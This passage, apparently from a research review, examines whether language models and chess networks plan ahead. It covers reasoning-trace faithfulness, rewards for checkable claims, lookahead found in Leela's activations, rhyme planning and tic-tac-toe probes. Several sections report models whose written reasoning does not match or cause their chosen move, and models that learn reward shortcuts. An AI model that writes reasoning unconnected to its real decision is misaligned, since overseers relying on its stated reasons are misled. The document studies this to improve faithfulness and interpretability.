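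General-purpose models now play at about the level of a strong club player. In November 2026, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public leaderboard tied to the rating scale of the chess website Lichess, put Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243, GPT-6 Astra at 1996 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867. On such scales, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. Carbon's rating is based on 13 games and could plausibly be anywhere from 2038 to 2449, but *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rated 39 models on a separate scale, ranks the three in the same order.

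One model on the leaderboard, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (2023), outputs a move without writing out any reasoning. Its rating of 1643 is level with that of GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort (1587), given the uncertainty in both. Specialised networks do much better. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) notes that a chess network from Google DeepMind reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 without any search. The engine that supplied the network's training data had done the planning beforehand.

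For most general models, though, writing out the reasoning helps a great deal. GPT-5.1 has a rating of 1430 at high effort and 487 with reasoning switched off. Switching reasoning off is a crude way of deleting all of it, and the lower rating shows that the text contributes to the choice of move. It does not show that lookahead is the useful part, since a model can also use the text to keep track of the pieces or rule out illegal moves. Longer reasoning is not a reliable sign of stronger play either. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, GPT-5.5 used about six times as many tokens per turn as Claude Fable 5.2 and had a slightly lower rating.

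### Training on moves and training on lines

Dionisopoulos and colleagues began with Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, a small general model that produced a legal move only 8% of the time. They trained it in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples. One set of examples, Best Move, pairs a board with the engine's preferred move and nothing else. The other, Best Line, pairs a board with four to six plies of best play by both sides, followed by the expected change in the engine's evaluation:

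e8c8 f3d2 h5g6 d1e1 g6c2 d2c4 [Δ-21]

Each group of four characters gives the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. In the main comparison, both training sets also contained some other chess material, including reasoning written by a larger model. Each set totaled 60 million tokens.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote out its reasoning and then answered. It had to choose a move, pick the best or worst of five moves, or list a piece's legal moves. The reward depended only on the answer, so training put no direct constraint on the reasoning.

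| After reinforcement learning | Trained mainly on single moves | Trained mainly on lines |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a legal move | 98% | 93% |
| Average rank of its legal moves (best = 1, worst = 0) | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Found the best of five moves | 60% | 57% |
| Found the worst of five moves | 58% | 62% |
| Share of moves named in its reasoning that were legal | 83% | 88% |
| Reasoning quality, before and after this stage | 5.0 → 2.2 | 4.9 → 5.1 |

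The two models play about equally well, though the move-trained model is somewhat better when it chooses freely. Their reasoning is very different. To measure faithfulness, the researchers had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, read 400 traces from each model and score from 1 to 10 how well the final answer fitted the reasoning. They told it to ignore whether the chess was correct. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with one human expert's and at 0.43 with another's, so they are a usable but rough measure.

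The quality score in the table averages faithfulness with two other ratings, for how effective and how efficient the reasoning is. Since no rating can be below 1, an average of 2.2 means that the move-trained model's faithfulness was at most about 4.7. One trace that scored 1 discusses moving the king to f2 and says the rooks could be activated, but the model then plays b2b3, which the trace never mentions. After training, the reasoning had less to do with the move but was more accurate in one respect, as 83% of the moves it named were legal, up from 48%.

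Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that a model trained on lines (sequences of moves) learns how positions change and what they are worth, and can use this knowledge when it reasons in writing. They suggest that a model trained on single moves learns only what to play. It has good judgement but cannot put it into words, and its text may rationalise a move it has "already decided" on.

The second half of this explanation fits well with how reinforcement learning works. Suppose a model's immediate choice of move is right half the time, and the move its written analysis recommends is right a third of the time. If only right answers are rewarded, training will favour the immediate choice, and nothing will push the model to make its analysis agree with it. The evidence for the first half is mixed. On 600 checkmate problems with unusual sets of pieces, where remembered patterns should help less,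 the line-trained model solved 8.5% and the move-trained model 5.3%. But the move-trained model scored higher, 71% to 65%, on factual questions about a board, such as whether one piece could capture another.

Training on lines did not preserve the quality of the reasoning in every run. In smaller trials with 15 million tokens, the quality score fell from 4.7 to 3.1 for the line-based mixture and from 4.7 to 2.4 for the single-move mixture, so the benefit may depend on the amount of line data. A model trained on single moves first and lines afterwards played best of all, with an average rank of 0.83, and its quality score fell only from 5.1 to 4.8. Apparently a model can have strong intuition about moves and still write reasoning that matches the move it plays. All these results come from one base model.

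### Why written tree search was poor training data

The obvious way to train a model to search in writing is to give it examples of written searches. Dionisopoulos and colleagues used a program to build search trees with Stockfish and put them into words. The text starts with a candidate move, lists the likely replies with a numerical value for each position, drops bad branches, and ends with the minimax choice. It contains no false statements about the board.

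Verbalised search was among the least useful types of training data tested. With the same number of training tokens, a model trained on it reached an average move rank of 0.53 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.71 for a model trained on single moves. It also did worse than a model trained on a larger model's ordinary, error-prone reasoning (0.60).

The researchers blame the stock phrases in the verbalised trees. After training on these trees, a small test model could predict 71% of the tokens in unseen examples with near certainty, compared with 29% for single moves and 24% for lines, so most of each example taught it nothing about chess. Another likely problem is that the text gives Stockfish's values without showing how Stockfish got them. A model that copies the format has to guess the values at the ends of the branches, and minimax applied to bad guesses picks bad moves. With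 either problem, a model can learn to write out a tree search without choosing better moves.

### Consistency and causation

A judge who reads the trace and the move together can tell whether they agree, but not whether the trace produced the move. The difference is easiest to see in notation adapted from Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. The probability that a model plays move a in position s is

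π(a | s) = Σᵣ π(r | s) π(a | s, r),

where r ranges over all the traces the model might write. The trace influences the move if π(a | s, r) changes when one trace replaces another and the position stays the same.

When a model can capture a queen for free, it will almost always write about the capture and make it, so a judge will rate the reasoning trace and the move as fully consistent. But if the model would have taken the queen whatever it had written, the position determined both the text and the move, and swapping in another trace would not change what it played.

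Reasoning text can also affect a move that it does not support. For example, a trace that recommends a rook move but discusses the king's safety at length might make a king move more likely. The move-trained model's reasoning may therefore have influenced its play in ways that a judge would not recognise. Its low score still shows that it often did not act on its stated reasons, though a high score would have been only weak evidence that it did.

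### Hiding the move in an explanation

A stricter form of the consistency test is to hide the move and see whether it can be inferred from the reasons given. For *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) collected explanations for 200 Lichess endgame puzzles, mainly from GPT-4.1-mini. That model is a weak chess player by current standards, and only about half of its moves were legal. She removed explicit mentions of moves, then gave the board and the remaining text to a second model, the decoder, and had it guess the move. Recoverability is the share of explanations for which the decoder guesses correctly.

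When GPT-4.1-mini decoded its own explanations, it recovered its move 38% to 40% of the time, depending on the style of explanation. But a model shown the same board may choose the same move again regardless of the explanation. Parfenova's controls used two other decoders on 50 of the puzzles and compared different kinds of text.

| What the decoder saw | Llama-3.3-70B recovered the move | Qwen3-32B recovered the move |
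|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Board and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Board and explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Board and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Unmasked text mostly reveals the answer. Masked text improves the decoder's score by at most two or three percentage points over the board alone, and the margin of error includes zero. In pawn endings, GPT-4.1-mini's moves were easier to recover from explanations that mentioned a typical chess theme, such as promoting a pawn (55% against 26%), but those moves were hardly more often correct (14% against 11%).

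High recoverability would show that an explanation contains information specific to the move, but not that this information led to the move, because a justification written afterwards can be just as specific. Low recoverability is also hard to interpret. Masking may remove the actual reason for the move, since "the pawn on e5 can advance" is both a reason and a clue, and a decoder that plays badly may miss a good hint. Parfenova therefore treats recoverability as a test of what an explanation communicates, not of what caused the decision.

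Her experiment with irrelevant explanations does test causation, though in a different model from the one that wrote them. Qwen2.5-32B assigned a probability to every legal move in the 50 puzzles, with and without an explanation in its prompt. The correct move was among its top three choices 42% of the time with the board alone, and 26% of the time when the prompt included a brief explanation of a different puzzle. The share fell from 40% to 22% with calculation-style explanations and from 36% to 30% with teaching-style ones.

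The board had not changed, so the text must have shifted the model's preferences. A model that reads chess prose before choosing a move can clearly be influenced by it, even when the prose is about another position. But this influence was harmful, and the correctly matched explanations, once masked, did not reliably raise the ranking of the right move. Showing that text causes a move is therefore not enough to show that the model plans with it.

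### Rewarding claims that a program can check

If the text drifts because reinforcement learning rewards only the move, rewarding the text as well might stop the drift. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* with two models of about 8 billion parameters. They first used 10,000 examples to teach each model a fixed format, in which it goes through three candidate moves in turn. For each move, the model states whether it is a capture or a check, predicts how play would continue, and estimates the chance of winning. It then names the best move. Because each claim has a set place, a program can extract it and check it against the rules or Stockfish, without a second language model as judge.

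During reinforcement learning, the total reward for a trace was

R = R_form + R_acc + λ Σₖ wₖrₖ.

R_form rewards the right format, and R_acc rewards a good move. Each rₖ scores one type of claim from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much the claims count relative to the move. During training, the weights wₖ shift towards the types of claim the model still gets wrong, so it cannot earn most of its reward from easy ones such as spotting captures.

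The researchers compared three versions of each model on puzzles it had not seen. Consistency here is the share of positions in which the model chose the move it had given the highest chance of winning.

| | Correct move | Consistency | Average error in the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, format training only | 21.2% | 96.1% | 0.310 |
| Then rewarded for moves | 53.4% | 72.1% | 0.452 |
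| Then rewarded for moves and claims | 53.6% | 97.8% | 0.218 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, format training only | 21.5% | 97.8% | 0.346 |
| Then rewarded for moves | 54.1% | 31.2% | 0.732 |
| Then rewarded for moves and claims | 54.5% | 98.5% | 0.286 |

Rewarding only the move more than doubled accuracy but made the analysis unreliable. R1-Distill-Llama's consistency of 31.2% is about what it would get by choosing at random among three candidates. Its estimates were also less accurate than writing 50% every time, which can never be off by more than 0.5. Rewarding the claims fixed both problems without reducing accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in school-level arithmetic problems, where a much smaller model's consistency fell from 82% to 62% with rewards for answers alone and reached 89% with rewards for claims as well.

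These results complicate the case for training on lines. The format examples included predicted continuations, yet both models still became inconsistent when the reward depended only on the move. The examples were few, and Kim and colleagues used a stricter measure than a judge's impression, so the findings don't directly contradict each other. But practice in writing out future moves is evidently not enough to keep a model's move consistent with its written reasoning.

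The accuracy figures cast doubt on whether the repaired reasoning affected the models' moves. If the models had been choosing by their written estimates, halving the error in those estimates should have led to noticeably better moves, but accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point. A simple explanation is that the network already favoured a move, and the extra reward taught it to write an accurate analysis that happened to support that move. Alternatively, the estimates, still off by more than 20 percentage points on average, may have been too coarse to separate good candidates from each other. Swapping the estimates for two candidates in a finished trace and letting the model choose again would help to decide between these explanations.

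Reasoning can also influence the move without being lookahead. When Kim and colleagues rewarded only the move and skipped the format training, models learned shortcuts such as looking for the symbol "#", which marks checkmate in chess notation. A model that scans a list of moves for that symbol is using its text to choose, but it doesn't need to look ahead because the notation already shows which move gives checkmate. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, one such model often went through legal moves one by one with little analysis. It was right 86% of the time when it wrote 256 to 512 tokens and 27% of the time when it wrote more than 1,024. Harder positions probably account for some of that difference. Still, when the researchers halved the limit, the model's traces settled at about 200 tokens and it was about as accurate, so much of the extra writing had been unnecessary.

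### Search written in moves alone

Shen and colleagues removed prose from the reasoning altogether by training models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch on human games, so that chess moves were the only language the models learned. Each model then learned to write a tree of several possible continuations before choosing a line. The researchers also controlled for memorisation more thoroughly than is possible with a commercial model, by ensuring that the games, training puzzles and test puzzles shared no positions.

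Before reinforcement learning, models of every size became more likely to solve a puzzle at the first attempt even when they were trained on the solutions alone, without traces. The advantage of traces appeared in the larger models, which were more likely to find the solution at least once in 16 attempts. Written continuations seem to help by leading a model to try moves it otherwise wouldn't have. This affects what the model plays, but it is different from working out which move is best.

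Reinforcement learning then rewarded a model only if it got every move of the solution right. This training led the models to consider more and better alternatives, but the maximum depth of their search trees stayed about the same, and they still struggled with continuations of more than five moves. In the four-in-a-row tournament, too, winning was correlated with the breadth of search but not with its depth.

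Unlike the others, these models became more likely to play the best move they had considered, although nobody rewarded them for consistency. This may be because their traces consist of the same moves they had spent all their earlier training predicting, so they could always write what they knew. However, nobody swapped the traces to test whether they affect the move played, and a network that gets better at recognising good moves will list and play them more often even if they don't.

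### A strong player that explains itself

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, the best chess player among models that write explanations. QUEEN connects a small language model to Leela, a chess network that plays at close to superhuman strength without search and seems to represent later moves internally. In each of seven rounds of training, QUEEN explained a position and then the three positions that followed from its most promising moves. Another language model combined these explanations into a better one for the original position, and QUEEN trained on the result.

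Bhaskar and colleagues report that the model's rating, measured over 32 games, rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in Lichess blitz. *CHSM8* (2026) reports a rating of 2354 from a separate test of 200 games against other opponents. That is still well above the rating of about 1110 for C1-4B, an earlier model that reasons about chess in text.

To test whether QUEEN was just copying Leela's preferred move and then explaining it, the researchers took 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves. QUEEN agreed with Leela in 46% of them, which suggests that it is not simply copying. But this does not show that the explanation determined the move. QUEEN could still settle on a move before writing the explanation, either by forming its own preference from what Leela passes to it or by copying Leela imperfectly. Leela's input is essential. When the researchers replaced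 it with a written list of the pieces at an early stage of training, the share of tactical puzzles in which the model's first move was sound fell from 74% to 10%.

In the example that Bhaskar and colleagues print, QUEEN names its best move before discussing the opponent's reply, so that discussion cannot have influenced the move. QUEEN's training did involve looking ahead, since it repeatedly examined the positions its moves would lead to. By the time QUEEN plays, much of that work is already stored in its weights, and the lines it writes out may correctly explain why the move is good without showing how it found the move.

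## Plans inside the network: chess, rhyme and tic-tac-toe

QUEEN gets much of its strength from Leela, a chess network that produces no text. Leela normally guides a tree search in the Leela Chess Zero engine, but it can also choose moves on its own. To do so, it passes the position through its layers once and outputs a probability for each legal move. Any planning it does in this mode has to happen in its activations.

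Leela has learned only chess, not language, but it is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Studying it can therefore show whether a transformer can learn to look ahead. Its strength as a player does not settle this, because it learned from the results of tree searches.

### A future move in Leela's activations

Leela treats each of the 64 squares as a token with its own activations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) guessed that the network would represent a future move, if at all, on the square the piece leaves or the square where it lands. The landing square mattered most, and they are not certain why.

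Many positions don't call for lookahead, so the researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line. They kept the puzzles that Leela solved but a smaller version of it did not, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then checkmates on h4. If Leela chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, its activations on h4 should affect the choice, even though the rook is not there yet.

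The researchers tested this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. They ran Leela on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece removed. They then reran the puzzle, replacing the activations on one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If this made the winning move much less likely, the original activations held information that the choice depended on. The researchers picked alterations that had a large effect on Leela and a small effect on the weaker network, to target what Leela does beyond simple rules of thumb.

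They measured the effect in log odds, which for a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). In layer 10, patching the landing square of the follow-up (the rook move in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would take a move from 50% to 13%. The only other squares with large effects were the altered square and the first move's own landing square. Patching the most sensitive of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take a move from 50% to 37%.

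In later layers the first move's landing square matters most, so information about the follow-up has to reach that square. Attention heads carry information between squares, with a weight for each pair. In a head called L12H12, Jenner and colleagues set only the weight linking the landing squares of the first move and the follow-up to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, far more than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

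Other heads connect squares that a particular piece can move between. When the follow-up was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of its landing square, which should hide what the rook could do from there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles whose best line continued past the follow-up. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

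A probe identified the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, while the same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. The 92% applies to a selected set of puzzles, all of which Leela had solved and each of which had one best line.

In these puzzles, Leela represents a future move, and altering that representation changes the move it plays now. This is planning by the definition used here, and Leela does it without writing anything down. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play, and they could not describe the whole algorithm or say how much lookahead matters in ordinary positions.

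### Longer lines and competing lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, followed the best line further. In most of the longer puzzles, patching the landing square of the player's third move affected the choice of the first move. A probe could also identify the player's fourth move, seven plies into the line, but with low accuracy.

Cruz also collected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two good first moves about equal probability. Disrupting the activations for the follow-up to one move often made Leela more likely to play the other, as we would expect if the network compares the consequences of its moves.

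The mechanism depends heavily on the type of position. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the third move lands on a different square, as in the knight sacrifice. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles in a way that favoured such sacrifices. The first move and the reply land on the same square in 83% of the puzzles they kept, compared with 47% of those they started from.

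Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The rook will later give checkmate on h4, but that square also has a geometric relation to the pieces already on the board. A network could learn that this arrangement favours the knight move and react to it as Pengi would, without looking ahead. The rook-head experiment makes a simple pattern less likely, because Leela's choice depended on what a rook could do from a square it had not reached. Cruz suggests testing positions unlike any in the training data, which would be a stronger test of the pattern-matching account.

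### A correct plan that does not decide the move

Leela can find the winning line and still play a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used the logit lens, which shows the move the network would choose if its remaining layers contributed nothing. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not at the output. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they counted 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

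Lookahead seems to work in the forgotten puzzles too. A probe found the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and cutting the same weight in L12H12 again made the correct move much less likely in over a tenth of cases. But 87% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Its later layers increasingly favour safe positions, which is sensible in most games. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on these puzzles, it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average, so the training objective is not the cause of these failures.

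To test whether caution was overriding the plan, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations in a late layer so that Leela put less weight on the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. But in a general set of puzzles, the shift also let Leela solve 34% of those it had not solved at any layer. The shift may therefore make Leela take more risks in general, which helps in puzzles because so many reward a sacrifice. Better evidence for a late override is that in 63% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the last feed-forward layer, the final block of computation before the output.

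The result resembles the four-in-a-row finding, except that here the unused lookahead is in the activations instead of the text. Even when a plan inside a network makes the right move more likely, the network may still choose a different one.

### A causal definition for language models

Language models sometimes have to prepare for a future word, though they have no board squares where researchers can expect to find a future move. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines internal planning for a word by two causal conditions. In forward planning, the model has a representation of the word that causes it to write that word later, with at least one token in between. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that the planned word fits.

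The second condition excludes many cases that look like planning. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and removing that representation would stop it from writing "Austin". But it would write "is" first whatever the capital was, so Austin did not influence the word leading up to it. Reading a future word from the activations is even weaker evidence of planning. A probe could easily predict what comes next from a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though counting does not require a plan.

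To find representations they could manipulate, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that imitates one block of a model's computation by way of a long list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. It turns the block's input h into features

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

and predicts the block's output as W_dec z + b_dec, where the matrices W and the vectors b are learned and f is a fixed function. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as accountancy, and researchers can switch it off or turn it up. A sparse autoencoder has the same form, but it reconstructs the activations it was given instead of predicting a block's output.

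In their simplest task, a model continues sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". It has to write "an" before "accountant", but "a" before most other jobs. The smallest Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters sometimes wrote "an" where it was needed, and the 14-billion model did so more than 80% of the time. The smaller models sometimes found the answer but failed to match the earlier word to it. In a similar task with "is" and "are", they could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

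Switching off the features for the planned word made the correct "an" less likely. When a model had failed, multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The effect became much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so most of it passes through intermediate steps that select the article, rather than coming from a direct association between the accountancy features and "an". This is internal planning by their definition, although it reaches only one word beyond the article.

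### Rhyming couplets

Rhyming requires preparing further ahead. The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examined Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The rhyme changed, and the words before it changed to fit, so the example meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. However, it is one of a small number of examples, all from a single closed model.

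Hanna and Ameisen tried to reproduce the rhyming result with 985 opening lines. The largest Qwen-3 model in this experiment, with 14 billion parameters, rhymed about 60% of the time. When they turned down the features for the first line's rhyme and turned up those for another, the model ended its line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning.

To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without this intervention. They then had the model finish both versions while they continued to steer it towards the new rhyme. The steered line was no easier to finish, though it should have been if the model had built it to suit the new rhyme. The internal evidence suggests that the model writes most of the second line with little planning. Near the end, features that mark the approaching line ending cause it to attend back to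 the first line and retrieve the sound it must match.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reached a more positive conclusion with 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for lines with another, and multiplied the difference by 1.5. Adding the result at a single token steered the model from the second rhyme to the first. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards rhymes with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

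Their test for backward planning removes the last word of the second line and asks the model to complete the line without seeing the first. If the model had chosen the earlier words to lead to a certain rhyme, it should still tend to produce that rhyme. All 23 models did so more often than chance, and the success rate was similar for steered lines. In all 23 models, steering towards a different answer to a question also changed the choice between "a" and "an".

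The two findings conflict less than they appear to. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model could still see the first line and was still being steered, so it could find a rhyme at the last moment however the second line had begun. That would hide a modest amount of preparation, which would show up once the first line was removed. Their rule for finding rhyme features also missed many of them, so their intervention was probably weaker. Hanna and Ameisen state at one point that even large models do not plan backward in couplets, but they conclude from this test only that strong backward planning is lacking.

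Maar and colleagues' result also has an alternative explanation. "Light" and "bright" rhyme with "night", but they are also related in meaning. A steering vector made from lines that end in such words may carry some of that meaning along with the sound, so "golden" could appear because the vector shifted the topic. A cleaner test would use rhyme families whose words share only their sound.

### A plan or a reminder?

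Whether rhyme information counts as a plan also depends on where it is stored. Suppose a model writes its second line without planning the rhyme, and looks back at the last word of the first line only when it needs one. Changing the activations on that word would still change the rhyme, because it would alter the model's record of what it had to match. A plan made before the second line begins might instead be stored at the line break.

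In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two places in models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three model families, and the signal there grew stronger with model size. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at one place with those from a line with a different rhyme, a method called activation patching. The table shows how often the second line took on the new rhyme when they patched every layer.

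| Model | Patched at the last word of the first line | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models Ma and Rui tested, only Gemma 3 27B relied on the information at the line break. In the others, a probe could detect the information, but it had almost no effect on the rhyme. Maar and colleagues found much the same with steering, which had a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2 9B.

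Successful steering at the last word is therefore weak evidence of a plan, and the case for planning in most of these models depends on changes in the middle of the line. Even in Gemma-3-27B, the line break may hold a copy of the sound to be matched rather than a chosen word. Ma and Rui found five attention heads that copy this information from the last word to the line break, but they did not test whether the information affects the words leading up to the rhyme. Their patching experiments also used only five pairs of opening lines.

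Writing a couplet is much simpler than playing a game, because the model writes every word itself and has no opponent to predict or outcomes to compare. At most, the rhyme experiments show that a target several words away can influence what a language model writes now.

### Tic-tac-toe models that write plans

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* looked for strategic knowledge inside small language models trained to play tic-tac-toe, and found little. The models had 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning rewarded them for optimal moves. The best, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, went from choosing optimal moves 8% of the time to about 76%. It did almost as well on boards it had not seen in training, so it was not just recalling the answer to each board. It also drew all 16 complete games it played against one of the smaller commercial models.

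This model wrote the plan "to force a win" quoted at the beginning, which misdescribed the board. So it had room to write out conditional plans, and sometimes did. To find out what the moves might depend on, the researchers examined the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features, drew a map on which similar boards lie close together, and measured how clearly the map's main axis separated boards of different kinds. As a check, they trained probes on the raw activations. A probe score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect discrimination. The table compares the Qwen model before and after its game training.

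| What distinguishes the boards | Separation on the map's main axis | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5285 → 316 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Early, middle or late in the game | 274 → 2330 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Strategic situation (must block, guaranteed win and so on) | 82 → 194 | 0.69 → 0.68 |
| Which boards are rotations or reflections of each other | 26 → 12 | 0.70 → 0.70 |

The score for rotations and reflections comes from a different test, which compares pairs of boards. Before training, whose turn it was dominated the map. After training, the stage of the game dominated instead, although the turn was still perfectly readable. The strategic situation, including wins by a fork, stayed faint on the map and became no easier to read, even though the model now chose good moves far more often. The paper concludes that training taught the model to rely more on information already explicit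 in the prompt, not to form new strategic concepts.

The researchers also tested the model's behaviour for symmetry. If someone rotates a tic-tac-toe board by a quarter turn, the best move rotates with it. The model chose corresponding moves on 56.7% of such pairs of boards when it had trained on boards of that shape, and on 57.7% when it had not. Some mismatches are harmless, because a position can have several equally good moves. On pairs where each board had a single best move, a perfect player would score 100%, but the model scored only 60.0% and 62.7%, respectively.

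This rules out a reliable understanding of symmetry, but it is a poor test of planning. A player can look ahead on each board without noticing that one is a rotation of the other. Its moves will also fail to match whenever it errs on just one of the two boards. On boards with a single best move, a version of the model trained on a random sample of boards was right 62% of the time. If success on one board were unrelated to success on its rotation, the model would be right on both only about 39% of the time. Its moves corresponded on 60.5% of such pairs, so it was somewhat consistent across orientations, perhaps because certain positions are easy in any orientation.

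### What the tic-tac-toe interventions located

To find out which activations determined the move, the researchers built 100 pairs of boards that differed only in the position of one opposing piece and had different best moves. They ran the model on one board and, at the point where it gives its answer, substituted the activations from the other board. Doing this in layer 25 of 28 made the model play the other board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 10 without the substitution. Activations from an unrelated board transferred that board's move in only 12 cases. The same substitution in layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

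A second intervention pushed the activations along the direction that separates X's turn from O's. It never made the model answer with the other player's move at any of the six layers tested. So although this direction stands out clearly on the map, it does not control the output by itself.

These experiments show that the choice is present in a late layer just before the model gives it, but they provide less evidence about how the model reached it. By layer 25 the activations may contain little more than the move about to be written, in which case transplanting them would transfer a finished decision. The lack of effect in earlier layers does not rule out planning, because the model could have done the relevant calculation at other tokens, whose activations the researchers did not transplant.

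### What a failure to find a plan shows

A probe can detect only what it is trained to detect. Jenner and colleagues probed for where a particular piece would go two plies later. The tic-tac-toe probes tested for general properties of the present board, such as whether the player had a guaranteed win, and none tested for the opponent's next move or the player's follow-up. A model could represent a specific reply without sorting boards into the researchers' categories. The strategic situation was still partly readable, since shuffled labels never gave a probe score above 0.56, but this readability was limited and did not improve with training.

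Another weakness of sparse autoencoders is that their features depend on the text used to train them. The researchers used general web text because an autoencoder trained only on tic-tac-toe might produce features that reflect the structure of the boards rather than that of the model. But an autoencoder trained on general text may have no feature for a fork. The probes on raw activations avoid this problem and also gave a negative result, which makes the finding considerably stronger. Letting the probes combine activations in more complex ways raised the score for the strategic situation only to 0.75 before training and 0.73 after it.

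Interventions can also miss things. When Ma and Rui patched attention heads in Gemma-3-27B one at a time, no head had a measurable effect on the rhyme, and patching the three most promising together had almost no effect. When they patched five, the second line took on the new rhyme 46% of the time. Stopping at three would have suggested that these heads did not matter. Similarly, Cruz's probes found information about the opponent's replies in Leela, although patching the squares of those replies had little effect.

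The timing of the measurements matters even more for a model that writes before it answers. The tic-tac-toe probes read a single token at the end of the prompt, in 11 of the model's 28 layers, so they would miss a reply that the model worked out while writing its trace. The measurements are evidence against a plan that is complete before the writing starts, but they don't show how the model's text and activations interact afterwards.

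The failure to find strategic planning in the tic-tac-toe models, which have 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, is also poor evidence about models many times larger. In Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, Qwen-3 models of that size could not even choose "an" in preparation for the next word, and the ability appeared only in larger models. Maar and colleagues found weak signs of planning at 1 billion parameters, so small size does not rule out planning.

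The models may have had little need to plan in tic-tac-toe. The game has only 5,478 reachable positions, and the best move often follows from something visible on the board, such as a line that needs blocking. The reward depended on the move and its format, so a model that could do well by recognising such cues did not need to learn to search. Leela plays chess, which is much harder, and Jenner and colleagues selected the positions where simple cues were least likely to be enough.

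The study therefore makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning gave these models a general understanding of strategy that was present before they started writing. It does not rule out narrower lookahead or a calculation spread over the trace. The same caution applies to probes for a model's beliefs about its opponents. A more direct way to look for a plan in the tic-tac-toe models would be to train a probe to predict the opponent's next move, apply it at every token of the trace, and then alter the representation it finds to see whether the model changes its own move.

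## Poker and bandits: from a stated rule to an action

In the four-in-a-row and chess studies, researchers had to infer which rule connected a model's reasoning to its move. A simpler method is to give the model a rule and check whether its action follows it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) did this with a small gambling task. Its result prompted much of the current discussion of a knowing-doing gap, in which a model states or computes the right choice but then makes a different one. The paper took the term from two 2024 studies, by Paglieri and colleagues and by Ruoss and colleagues, whose games were too complex for the gap to be measured precisely.

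### A rule for trying new buttons

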